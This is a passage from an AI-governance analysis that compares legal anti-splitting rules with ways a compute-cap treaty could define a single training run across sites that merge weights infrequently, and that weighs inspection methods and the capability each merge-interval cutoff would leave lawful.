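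Neither definition contains a test of purpose. A country that waited six seconds between peaceful explosions just to avoid forming a group would comply, although each explosion would still have to stay under 150 kilotons. The 1976 treaty does set up a joint commission where the parties can discuss ambiguous situations. It is hard to judge how well its definition would have worked, because both countries had stopped carrying out peaceful nuclear explosions by the time the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

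### Selling securities

A company that sells shares or other securities in the United States must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless it qualifies for an exemption. One exemption, Rule 506(b), lets a company raise any amount if it doesn't advertise the offering to the public. The company can sell to any number of "accredited" investors, mostly wealthy people and institutions, but to no more than 35 others. A company with 70 unaccredited buyers therefore has an incentive to describe one offering as two.

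The SEC's answer, which dates from 1933, is a doctrine called integration: if a company has artificially divided an offering, the parts count as one. SEC's *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities by Improving Access to Capital* (2021) describes how the test has changed. In the 1960s the agency listed five factors:

- whether the offerings are part of a single plan of financing;
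- whether they involve the same class of security;
- whether they take place at about the same time;
- whether buyers pay in the same form;
- whether the money is for the same general purpose.

In 1982 the SEC added a safe harbor guaranteeing that offerings more than six months apart would count as separate, regardless of the five factors. The factors still determined whether offerings closer together counted as one.

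The current Rule 152, which took effect in March 2021, cuts the period to 30 days, with an extra condition for some private offerings that follow an advertised one. The SEC reasoned that information now spreads much faster than in 1982, so after 30 days market developments would have diluted the effect of an earlier offer. It also thought a six-month wait could stop small companies from raising money when they needed it. For offerings less than 30 days apart, the SEC dropped the five factors. These offerings stay separate if the company can show that each is registered or exempt in its own right.

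As a backup, Rule 152 includes a test of purpose. A company loses the rule's protection if its offerings are part of a "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even if they technically comply. The SEC first proposed this exception only for the safe harbors, but extended it to the whole rule after a commenter suggested it.

Critics thought the new period was far too short. The association of state securities regulators warned that it could make integration meaningless, and several others asked for 90 days. The Consumer Federation of America objected that companies could now make a series of offerings that were clearly part of one financing plan.

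The SEC kept the shortened 30-day test but accepted that companies could exploit it by repeating offerings. A company could make a new Rule 506(b) offering every month and sell to 35 different unaccredited investors each time, or around 400 a year. The agency therefore added a running limit of 35 unaccredited investors across all of a company's Rule 506(b) offerings in any 90 days, which allows about 140 a year.

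Rule 152 also differs from both nuclear definitions because it compares offerings in pairs. Suppose offering B starts 20 days after A ends, and C starts 20 days after B ends. The safe harbor protects A and C from being combined, because they are more than 30 days apart, but it doesn't protect A and B or B and C. This prevents an endless chain of combined offerings, though it would be odd to combine B with both A and C and still treat A and C as separate.

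### Depositing cash

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The current version, in eCFR's *Aggregation*, also combines transactions from all of a bank's domestic branches.

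This window is fixed, so whether two transactions are added together depends on whether they fall in the same business day, not on how close together they are. A customer who deposits $6,000 on Monday morning and $6,000 that afternoon triggers a report. If the second deposit comes on Tuesday morning, the bank doesn't add the two together. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday are added together, even though they are further apart than the Monday and Tuesday deposits. The regulation gives no reason for choosing a day, but convenience is a likely one, since banks already balance their accounts daily.

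A customer could defeat the same-day rule by depositing $9,000 every day. A separate section therefore forbids splitting up transactions to evade a report, an offence known as structuring, even when the transactions are spread over several days or several banks. The two rules developed together. A 1987 notice to American brokers from the predecessor of FINRA, their current regulator, announced a single set of amendments that changed the same-day rule and introduced new civil penalties for structuring.

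A bank can apply the first rule using its own records, without asking why the customer came twice, but to prove structuring the authorities need evidence of what the customer intended.

Ordinary businesses that receive cash, such as car dealers, face the same $10,000 threshold but a much longer window. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires them to add up payments over 12 months if the payments belong to one transaction or to related ones. If a customer buys a car with three monthly payments of $4,000, the third brings the total to $12,000, and the dealer has 15 days to report it. Whether payments count together depends mostly on whether they are related, and the time limit mainly restricts how far back the dealer has to look.

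### Altering a factory

Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large factory or power station needs a demanding permit before making a change that would raise emissions of a pollutant by more than a set amount. Suppose the amount is 40 tons a year and a planned expansion would add 60. If the owner could call the expansion two projects of 30 tons each, neither would need that permit.

Under the law, regulators add up other changes at the same plant over five years, but only after a project has exceeded the set amount by itself. An owner can therefore avoid this check by splitting a project into small enough pieces.

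The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with splitting by combining projects that are "substantially related". EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) describes this as a technical or economic connection. For example, the owner may have planned two changes together or paid for them under the same investment project, or one change may be worth much less without the other. It isn't enough that both changes help the plant do its general job, because almost any two changes would pass that test.

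Timing matters less. The EPA doesn't treat changes as related just because they happen at the same time, but it presumes they are unrelated if they are three or more years apart. It measures the gap using the date each change was approved or, if no permit is needed, the date construction started.

The agency chose three years because changes that far apart probably belong to different planning and funding cycles. It also wanted a period short enough to fit between major rounds of construction, and noted that electric utilities schedule major turbine shutdowns every four to five years. Evidence that a company always intended to carry out an economically connected project in phases would probably overcome the presumption, even if the phases were more than three years apart.

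This approach is flexible, but the EPA has had doubts about its clarity. In 2006 the agency proposed writing its principles into the regulations, then gave up because it found a bright line too difficult to draw. It adopted the present approach as an interpretation in 2009, suspended it after an environmental group objected, and proposed to revoke it in 2010. The approach took effect in November 2018. It isn't a binding rule, and states that run their own permit programmes can define a project differently. An EPA proposal from May 2026 would let developers of data centres and other facilities start some site work before they have a permit. As described in Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026), the proposal doesn't address which projects count as one.

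### Why training is different

The passage of time makes some difference to most of these activities, which helps to justify using it as a dividing line.

| Rule | Period that separates two acts | Backup test | What changes as time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaties | More than 0.1 second in total, or more than 5 seconds between explosions | None for deliberate splitting | Explosions become easier to tell apart |
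| Securities | More than 30 days | Plan or scheme to evade | Investors' information goes out of date |
| Bank deposits | A new business day | Splitting to avoid a report | Very little |
| Factory changes | Three years (presumption only) | Evidence of a phased project | Joint planning becomes less likely |

Separating nuclear explosions in time removes most of what the cap was meant to prevent. Ten 150-kiloton explosions an hour apart release 1.5 megatons in total, but there is never a 1.5-megaton explosion, because each one starts without the energy of those before it. If ten training sites merge their weights every evening, though, each site starts the next morning from a model that contains the work of all ten. After 90 days they have one model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

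Waiting doesn't weaken this effect, because saved model weights don't decay. A developer could store ten finished copies for a year before averaging them and get exactly the same model as if it had averaged them the day training ended. Copies that train apart for longer often merge less well, but that depends on how much they train, not on how much time passes.

The developer also has much more control over the interval. It can change the time between merges by editing one number in a program, and experiments so far suggest that a slightly longer interval reduces capability very little. A utility can't easily move its turbine shutdowns to suit the EPA, and a company can't decide how quickly news reaches investors.

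Cash deposits are the closest match. Two $9,000 deposits add up to $18,000 whether the customer makes them a day or a month apart. Lawmakers used a short time window only for banks' routine reports. To deal with customers who spread their deposits out, they banned deliberate splitting over any length of time.

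## Can the interval be defined and checked?

The banks' same-day rule for cash works because the calendar defines a business day. A treaty that counted sites as one run when they synchronize often enough would need a similarly clear definition of "often enough" that a developer can't easily stretch. It would also need records that an inspector from a rival country can trust.

### Steps, tokens, hours or operations

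Researchers usually measure the interval in steps. This is probably the worst unit for a law, because the developer decides how much training goes into each step.

The ten sites in the earlier example each have about 120 H100s and train a model of 10^11 weights. If each step processes four million tokens, it takes about 20 seconds. Sites that merge every 500 steps then merge every 2.8 hours, after two billion tokens at each site. If the developer doubles the batch to eight million tokens, each step takes twice as long. The sites can then merge at the same times and after the same text, but the merges are 250 steps apart. Halving the original batch would put them 1,000 steps apart. Very large batches make training less efficient, but a factor of two usually makes little difference if the developer adjusts the learning rate.

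Each of the other units has a weak point too:

| Change | Steps between merges | Hours | Tokens per site | FLOP per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 2.8 | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Batch twice as large | 250 | 2.8 | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Chips half as fast | 500 | 5.6 | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Twenty sites of half the size | 500 | 2.8 | 1 billion | 6 × 10^20 |

How many hours an interval lasts depends on the chips and the size of the model. Kale and colleagues assume in their simulations that a step takes 0.1 seconds for a model with a billion weights and 4.9 seconds for one with a hundred billion, so 500 steps could last 50 seconds or 41 minutes. A single run can also use chips of different speeds. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google mixed two generations of its TPU chips in one run and got a model as good as one trained on a single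 type.

Measuring the interval in tokens avoids both problems. AutoLoCo, a method by He and colleagues that varies the interval, uses tokens because batches can contain different amounts of filler, so steps don't always contain the same amount of real text. But token counts depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, and two billion tokens take a hundred times as much computation in a model a hundred times as large.

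FLOP corrects for model size and is already the unit of the treaty's cap. It needs a counting convention, since chips can work with numbers of different precision. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by changing the number format. A developer can still lower the FLOP that each site performs between merges by splitting the same chips among more sites, which halves it in the last row of the table. A rule can prevent this by adding up the computation of all the sites, which comes to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in every row.

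Even pooled FLOP doesn't measure how far the copies drift apart, because drift also depends on the learning rate, which developers normally lower as training goes on. He et al. cite a published schedule, the Quadratic Synchronization Rule, that makes the interval four times as long whenever the learning rate halves. A fixed legal limit would therefore allow more drift early in a run than late.

FLOP is still the soundest unit in theory, but inspectors have no tamper-proof meter for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Measuring clock time requires only dated records. A developer can lengthen the interval in hours by using slower chips, but chips half as fast would take 180 days to train the model instead of 90. A developer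 can change the number of steps with almost no penalty. Days or hours would probably be the better choice for a treaty that had to work soon.

### Methods with no single interval

In ordinary DiLoCo, the sites merge all the weights at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into parts of a few layers each and merges them in turn, to avoid sending the entire model in one burst. Every part has the same interval but a different starting point. With two parts and an interval of H = 100 steps, the sites merge the first part at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250.

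So the sites merge some part of the model every 50 steps and each weight every 100, but they never merge the complete model at once. In bigger models, the possible readings are much further apart. A 108-layer model split into parts of three layers has 36 parts, so with H = 100 the sites would merge some part about every three steps. "The interval between merges" could then mean three steps or a hundred. The treaty wouldn't apply if it required a merge of the complete model.

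Developers have good reason to use this method regardless of the law. In a test with two sites and a model of a billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo matched the loss of data-parallel training after 250 billion tokens. The sites exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for data-parallel training, partly because they rounded each weight change to four bits.

The sites in that test also kept training while the merged values were in transit, and applied them a step late. In other tests, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, and two sites could apply the same merge at different steps. Kale and colleagues extended the delay to a whole interval. With daily merges, each site would send Monday's changes on Monday night and apply the average on Tuesday night. In their "eager" version, each site uses its own newest changes immediately and adds the others' when they arrive. With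 this method, lengthening the interval from 30 steps to 500 raised the loss by only about 2%.

Delay doesn't change how often the sites merge, but a merge could then be dated to when the sites send their changes, when the average is ready, or when a site applies it. The last is the most useful for a treaty, because a site doesn't build on the others' work until it applies the average. The definition must also cover partial merges, which a text would miss if it counted a merge only when sites replaced their weights. In some of the streaming experiments, each site instead set a weight halfway between its own value and the shared one.

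*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system without a common schedule. Each site trains at its own speed and reports to a central program, the synchronizer. For each part of the model, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of sites have reported, allows a short grace period for slower sites, and merges what it has received. A site with broken chips misses the merge and catches up later.

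Suppose the synchronizer merges once a day and needs at least six of the ten sites, and one site misses two merges in a row. That site's interval is three days, while the other nine sites' interval is still one day. If a treaty used the longest gap, a hardware failure could turn one run into two under the law. If it used the shortest gap, a site that received two updates within a minute after an outage would count as merging every minute.

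Douillard reports that Google used this system to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. On Gemma 4 models, the system averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for data-parallel training. The system also produces records that would help an inspector. For every part of the model, each site counts the steps and tokens since its last update and sends both counts to the synchronizer.

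AutoLoCo creates a different problem because it changes the interval during the run. After each merge, the program measures how far the copies moved and how well their changes agreed, and sets the next interval accordingly. The developer can't say in advance when the sites will merge, but can declare the shortest and longest intervals the program may choose. MIRI's draft could accommodate this, since it lets the treaty's technical staff approve a set of small changes to the training procedure before a run starts.

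An average interval can hide long periods without a merge, though it might seem simpler to use. In post-local SGD, an older method that He and colleagues mention, the sites merge at every step at first and switch to longer intervals later. If the ten sites merged at every step for nine days and then not again until day 90, they would have merged once every ten steps on average, despite going 81 days without merging.

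Hierarchical training has several synchronization intervals at once. He and colleagues cite HALoS, a method that merges in levels over slow networks. Suppose the ten sites are split evenly between two regions, and merge hourly within each region and monthly between the two. With a cutoff of one day, this would count as two runs of 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP each under the treaty.

The interval is harder to apply when sites are linked in a chain. If site A merges daily with B, and B merges daily with C, then A's work reaches C within about two days even though A and C never exchange anything directly. The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions counts a chain of explosions as one group, while the SEC's 30-day rule compares offerings in pairs. The treaty's approach suits training better, because B passes A's work on to C.

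### A definition that covers them

The treaty could fix the definition by measuring the interval as the time it takes for every weight to merge at least once. For Streaming DiLoCo, this gives H, however many parts the model is split into. This definition also works if the interval varies, as long as the treaty specifies which interval counts.

Requiring every weight to be merged is too strict, however. In federated learning, developers often leave some layers out of the merge so that each user keeps a personalised model, and under this definition their interval would be infinite. Other methods exchange a random selection of the weights each time. If each exchange covered a random 1%, the sites would send as much data in 100 exchanges as in one full merge, but they would need about 2,500 exchanges before they could expect to have covered all 10^11 weights.

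Adding up the merged weights avoids this. Each merge counts in proportion to the share of the weights it covers, so 36 parts merged once each make one full merge, and so do 100 random exchanges of 1%. The treaty can then count full merges over a rolling period, much as the SEC counts unaccredited investors over any 90 days. The text might read:

> Two sites belong to the same training run if, in any 30-day period, one receives at least N full merges that contain new training by the other. A merge of only some of the weights counts as a fraction of a full merge, equal to its share of the weights in training. A merge takes place when a site first uses another site's training to change its own weights, even if it keeps part of their old values. If two sites each belong to the same run as a third, all three belong to one run.

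N sets the cutoff, with 30 corresponding to daily merging and 4 to roughly weekly merging. Because the count covers 30 days, a missed merge or a hurried one after an outage makes little difference. A low average merge frequency doesn't exempt a post-local SGD run, since the first nine days in the example contain far more than 30 merges. The word "new" prevents double counting in hierarchies. After a monthly merge between two regions, the hourly merges within each region keep circulating the other region's old contribution, which shouldn't count again. A single merge after day 90 scores zero because no site receives anything back.

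Counting merges also fits the evidence on capability, which suggests that the number of merges may matter more than the number of steps between them. But the definition covers only copies that exchange weights or weight changes. It doesn't apply to distillation, or to experts that a developer trains separately and joins at the end.

### What the network traffic would show

An inspector outside the building might try to infer the interval from the amount of data that leaves it. At two bytes per weight, a copy with 10^11 weights is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits. If a site sends one full copy per merge, its average rate in one direction is

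1.6 × 10^12 bits / seconds between merges

With steps of 20 seconds, this gives:

| Merge | Average one-way rate | Sent by each site in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 80 Gbit/s | 78,000 terabytes |
| Every 500 steps | 160 Mbit/s | 156 terabytes |
| Once a day | 18.5 Mbit/s | 18 terabytes |
| Once a week | 2.6 Mbit/s | 2.6 terabytes |
| Once every 30 days | 0.6 Mbit/s | 0.6 terabytes |

The 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's definition of a cluster falls between the first two rows, very close to the first. Sites that merged every four steps would average 20 Gbit/s, which is below the threshold, and daily merging needs less than a thousandth of 25 Gbit/s. Scher and colleagues chose the figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident.

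Connection speed is becoming a less reliable guide even to whether merging is frequent. In simulations by Kale and colleagues, data-parallel training of a model with 100 billion weights needs 471.5 Gbit/s between sites. Their eager method, which has a whole interval to deliver each merge, needs 0.4 Gbit/s.

Measuring actual traffic is more informative, but the inspector must also know the size of the model and how many bits the sites send per weight. An average of 18.5 Mbit/s fits daily merges at two bytes per weight, but also merges every six hours if the sites round to four bits, as in the streaming experiments. Timing might help, since daily merges would show up as one burst of heavy traffic a day, but streaming methods spread the same data evenly because that is more efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates traffic monitoring and bandwidth caps as weak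 safeguards and favors chip registries, whistleblowers, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

### Finding split workloads in cloud records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record much of what an inspector would want to know. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to use those records. It assumes that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they share data about large workloads with each other or with a regulator. It also assumes that a developer wants the model within about 18 months.

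Their method has two stages. The first sorts workloads by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. They set the threshold for total operations low because each piece of a split run is below the legal limit. For a limit of 10^26, they suggest flagging workloads from 10^24.

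To find pieces that belong together, the second stage adds up a customer's flagged workloads that ran one after another. It also adds up those that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If a combined total passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a few years, somebody inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they reason from assumptions and don't test the method on real workloads. They think low-communication training would still stand out because, even after a thousandfold reduction, a frontier run would exchange a lot of data at regular intervals. They say the method fails for copies that exchange almost nothing while they train, such as experts that a developer joins at the end.

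How early that failure begins depends on the threshold for exchanged data. Seferis and Fist would set it a few orders of magnitude below the model's size times the expected number of updates. For one of the ten sites, that product is the 78,000 terabytes in the table above. A threshold a thousand times lower, 78 terabytes, would catch merges every 500 steps but miss daily ones. A threshold of 7.8 terabytes would catch daily merges but miss weekly ones. Lowering the threshold to catch rarer merges would also give inspectors more innocent transfers to investigate. To catch monthly merges, it would have to be below 0.6 terabytes. A company could easily exceed that by copying its training data from one site to another, since the text for one of these runs, 1.5 × 10^12 tokens, takes up about six terabytes.

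The records also have gaps. According to Ansari, cloud companies could use their billing and hardware data for monitoring today, but each sees only its own customers, and chips owned by developers don't appear in the data. Software has identified training workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when customers weren't trying to hide anything. Accuracy falls when training is spread over several companies, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate evasion. Kryś and colleagues agree that data volumes and network addresses might reveal copies that train in parallel, but expect this to be hard unless cloud companies share information. They also doubt that the regularity of merges will be a reliable signal, and think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

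### What inspectors could check on site

The ten sites are easier to inspect than an unknown customer's workloads, because MIRI's draft requires each of them to be declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and judge that inspectors could control declared facilities even if the compute threshold were low. Hidden facilities are much harder to find. Satellites reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, whereas each of the ten sites has about 120.

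Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Five would restrict the speed or delay of connections between chips, four would require cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and three would have somebody rerun declared workloads. The proposals use these checks to find forbidden training in general, but several of the checks could also help establish how often sites merge.

Declared code is the simplest evidence. It contains the interval, or the rule that sets it, along with the size of the model and the number format. From these an inspector can calculate how much data the sites should exchange. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows continuous measurement of network traffic at declared sites, so inspectors could compare the expected traffic with the actual traffic. If the code sets a weekly interval and the measured traffic is seven times the expected amount, the developer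 would need to explain the difference.

Logs would show each merge, and counters like those in *Decoupled DiLoCo* would supply almost exactly what the definition above requires. The developer writes these logs, but an inspector can check them against saved copies of the weights, which the draft lets the treaty's technical staff request. In ordinary DiLoCo, copies at two sites are identical just after a merge and then drift apart. If the sites merged weekly and inspectors kept a copy from each site every day, they would see the distance between copies grow for a week and then fall sharply. With the eager method, the drop would be smaller because the copies never become identical. Comparing two copies takes very little computation, but storing daily copies from all ten sites for 90 days would take 180 terabytes.

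Inspectors could also rerun part of the training. They would start from a saved copy of the model, repeat an hour of the declared steps on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Chips don't reproduce long calculations exactly, so the two would match only approximately, but a merge with nine other sites should cause a much larger difference.

Such spot checks work best when merges are frequent. Suppose a developer declares that a site trains alone, but it merges every day. A randomly chosen hour has a 1 in 24 chance of containing a merge. Fifty such checks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one merge and would use about 2% of the site's training computation. The chance falls to 26% with weekly merges and 7% with monthly merges.

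If the sites merge their copies only after day 90, the copies drift apart until then just as unrelated models would, and the logs correctly show no merges. The only evidence before the merge is the plan, which exists in people's heads and messages. Five of the eight proposals protect whistleblowers, and four provide for interviews or other human sources. The draft by Scher and colleagues protects people who report planned violations as well as actual ones. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them and offers them and their families asylum.

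A credible report can lead to a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but only if the United States and China both agree. The host country must then grant access within 24 hours, though it doesn't have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Since averaging ten finished copies takes an afternoon, inspectors would often arrive after the merge and have to reconstruct it from files and witnesses.

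## What would each cutoff leave lawful?

The simplest frequency rule treats sites as one training run if they merge at least as often as some cutoff, and as separate runs otherwise. Whatever the cutoff, the developer with ten sites can stay within the law by merging slightly less often. Whether the rule achieves anything depends on how good a model the developer would still get.

At 20 seconds per step, each site takes 388,800 steps in 90 days. If the sites merge every 500 steps, they merge every 2.8 hours, or 778 times in all. Merging daily (every 4,320 steps) gives 90 merges, merging weekly (every 30,240 steps) gives about 13, and merging monthly (every 129,600 steps) gives three.

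### How bad the merged model would have to be

Without merging, the developer can lawfully train a copy at one site with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Merging across ten sites is worthwhile unless infrequent merges degrade the model so much that it is no better than that one copy.

The power law that Charles and colleagues fitted to data-parallel training gives a rough idea of how much damage that would take. Under this law, ten times the computation lowers the loss by a factor of

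10^0.0477 = 1.116.

So the merged model would be better than a single copy unless its loss were nearly 12% higher than that of a data-parallel model trained at all ten sites. With eight sites or fewer, most published loss penalties are below 6%.

The same law converts experimental results into computation. If merging keeps a share *s* of the pooling gain, from 0 for a single site's model to 1 for data-parallel training, the equivalent computation for the ten sites is about

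9 × 10^23 × 10^s FLOP.

Keeping half the gain would be equivalent to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the treaty's cap. Like the earlier conversions, these figures are only a rough guide for a model this large.

### A cutoff at every step

A treaty might count sites as one run only if they merge at every step, as in data-parallel training. Merging every second step, or every thirtieth, would then be lawful.

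Developers who use DiLoCo wouldn't have to change anything. *LACCO* (2026), which tests ways to keep chips busy during merges, includes these results for ordinary DiLoCo with four sites and a model of 134 million weights:

| Interval (H) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.034 |
| 10 | 2.959 |
| 15 | 2.960 |
| 30 | 2.961 |
| 45 | 2.984 |
| 60 | 3.000 |
| 75 | 3.016 |

Merging every 10 to 30 steps gave the lowest loss. Merging every 5 steps gave a worse model, although different settings might have helped. A developer using this method would choose a lawful interval just to get a better model.

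Eight sites that merge every 30 steps train a model of 2.4 billion weights as well as data-parallel training would with about 80% of their pooled compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same experiments that going from one site to eight multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, which lowers the share to 67%. At 67% to 80%, the ten sites would have the equivalent of 6 or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, at least six times the cap.

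This cutoff would regulate only developers who synchronize distant data centres at every step, perhaps over the unused fibre-optic cables that Kryś and colleagues think large companies could use. A developer with an ordinary internet connection would be exempt, even if its model were just as good. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^21 at each of 14 sites if divided evenly, which is too little for MIRI's draft to require approval.

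### A cutoff of a few hours

If the cutoff were 2.8 hours, or 500 steps in the ten-site case, the best-known geographically distributed runs, such as Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1, would each count as one run because they all synchronized more often than that.

For now, such projects would mostly need approval rather than face a ban. Epoch AI estimates that the largest pretraining runs over the internet up to late 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. But it found that these projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would grow from the size of Covenant-72B to the cap in about three months.

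Large companies also have reasons unrelated to thresholds to train this way. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods and can use idle chips wherever they are. A cutoff of a few hours would cover that kind of training if the sites merge every few minutes.

A developer who wanted its sites to count separately could merge every three hours instead. Several experiments have merged every 500 steps, with widely different results. In Khaled and colleagues' experiment, four sites training a model with 150 million weights kept 75% of the pooling gain, which would amount to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the ten sites. OpenDiLoCo's 1.1-billion-weight model kept 53%, which would amount to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

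*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater damage in a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained at eight sites on 10 billion tokens. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet. The last two columns below apply the power law to the paper's perplexities.

| Interval (H) | Perplexity | Loss penalty | Pooled compute kept |
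|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 17.53 | None | 100% |
| 100 | 18.65 | 2% | 64% |
| 500 | 22.67 | 9% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 28.17 | 17% | 4% |

When synchronizing every 1,000 steps, the eight sites together achieved less than one site should have achieved alone. At every 500 steps, they kept 16% of their compute. The same share for the ten sites would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still above the cap. Even at these long intervals, the loss rises steadily, by 0.04 to 0.05 for each 100 steps added.

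The penalties for the ten sites would probably be lower than these. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with the interval, but Koneputugodage and colleagues used the same rate at every interval. Their run was also short, with only about 38 merges at an interval of 500, compared with 778 for the ten sites. With merges every 100 steps, training on three times as many tokens reduced the penalty from 2.2% to 1.6%.

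### A cutoff of a day

With a cutoff of one day, the developer could merge every 25 hours, making 86 merges in 90 days instead of 90. Each site would train alone for 4,500 steps between merges, more than twice the longest fixed interval in any published pretraining experiment.

The outcome beyond that limit depends on whether the damage comes from too few merges or from too many steps between them. If the number of merges matters most, the ten sites would keep over half of their pooled compute, the equivalent of 5 or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is based on the pretraining runs in which He and colleagues merged 73 and 100 times, which by the power law kept 63% and 55% of the pooled compute.

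Stich's proof for bowl-shaped losses suggests an intermediate rule, in which the tolerable interval between merges grows with the square root of the run's length. The ten-site run is about 16 times longer than Khaled and colleagues' run, so it should tolerate intervals about four times as long. Daily merging would then be equivalent to merging about every 1,070 steps in their experiment. At that interval, their sites kept about two thirds of the pooling gain, which would amount to 4 × 10^24. The same calculation with Koneputugodage and colleagues' results gives about 960 steps, an interval at which merging no longer helped at all.

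If only the number of steps matters, no experiment covers daily merging. It might therefore preserve more than half of the pooled compute or none of it.

A daily cutoff would also cover groups that merge their models overnight. Kryś and colleagues describe owners of private data, such as conversations, car telemetry and security camera footage, who could train a model together without handing the data over. Under MIRI's draft, counting such a group's members as one run would make no difference if their total compute stayed below 10^22 FLOP. A group that used more would need approval, or would have to merge less often and accept a worse model.

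### A cutoff of a week or a month

Under a weekly cutoff, the ten sites could lawfully merge every eight days, for a total of 11 merges. The closest measurement is Khaled and colleagues' run with 12 merges, which kept 41% of the pooling gain. For the ten sites, that would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But the copies in that run never went more than 2,000 steps between merges, and the ten sites' copies would go 34,560. In Koneputugodage and colleagues' experiments, even 19 merges were too few.

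The first merge is the most likely to fail. Copies can start from random weights if they merge often. Douillard and colleagues found that, with merges every 500 steps, starting from random weights instead of a partly trained model raised perplexity by only about 0.1. After eight days apart, copies that started from random weights might already be in different valleys of the loss landscape. Frankle and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers suggest that training one model for a while before copying it would help, but nobody has shown how long that training would need to be for a large language model.

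A monthly cutoff would allow only two merges in a 90-day run. If the sites merged every 31 days, the third merge would fall on day 93, so the developer would probably merge on days 45 and 90. No published pretraining experiment comes close to this schedule.

Fine-tuning is different, because none of the five cutoffs would take much away from a developer who fine-tunes copies of a model and merges them once. Wang and colleagues measured the chatbot performance of a Llama model with seven billion weights after each of several merges. Its score rose from 2.86 to about 3.80 after one merge, which was about 90% of the total improvement, and to about 3.90 after three, then began to fall. Single copies also did nearly as well as the merged model, so merging added little.

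A monthly cutoff would treat some routine work as a single run. For example, a company might let several teams fine-tune its model separately, merge their versions every two weeks and send the merged model back to the teams. A weekly cutoff would not count this as one run.

The table shows what the developer with ten sites could still lawfully do under each cutoff. For comparison, training a single site's model takes 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

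| Cutoff | Lawful schedule | Measured | Extrapolated to the ten sites | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Every 2 steps or more | Eight sites keep 67% to 80% of pooled compute at 30 steps | 6 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP | Results for ten sites and 10^11 weights |
| 2.8 hours | Every 3 hours, 720 merges | At 500 steps, two experiments keep 53% and 75% of the pooling gain, and a third keeps 16% of pooled compute | 1.5 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP | How much a longer run and better tuning help |
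| A day | Every 25 hours, 86 merges | Nothing at this interval; small models with 73 and 100 merges keep 63% and 55% of pooled compute | From no gain to 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Whether copies can train alone for 4,500 steps |
| A week | Every 8 days, 11 merges | Nothing at this interval; a small model with 12 merges keeps 41% of the pooling gain | From no gain to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Whether copies can train alone for 34,560 steps |
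| A month | Days 45 and 90, 2 merges | Nothing for pretraining | No basis for a figure | Almost everything about pretraining |

### What complying would cost

These comparisons with data-parallel training overstate what a cutoff takes away. Few developers with distant sites would merge at every step even if the law let them. What a cutoff costs a developer is

(loss at the shortest lawful interval) − (loss at the interval it would otherwise choose).

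In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, for instance, eight sites that merged every 240 steps had a loss of 3.008, 4.4% above data-parallel training. But a developer that would have merged every 120 steps anyway would have had a loss of 2.976. A cutoff that pushed it to 240 steps would raise that loss by only 1.1%, and a cutoff at 30 steps would not raise it at all.

He and colleagues changed the number of merges while keeping everything else the same. With four sites, going from 100 merges to 73 raised the training loss by 0.2%. When they also adjusted the outer update to suit the longer intervals, the loss was 0.5% lower than with 100 merges. A developer legally required to merge less often would have a reason to make such adjustments, and might see no increase in loss.

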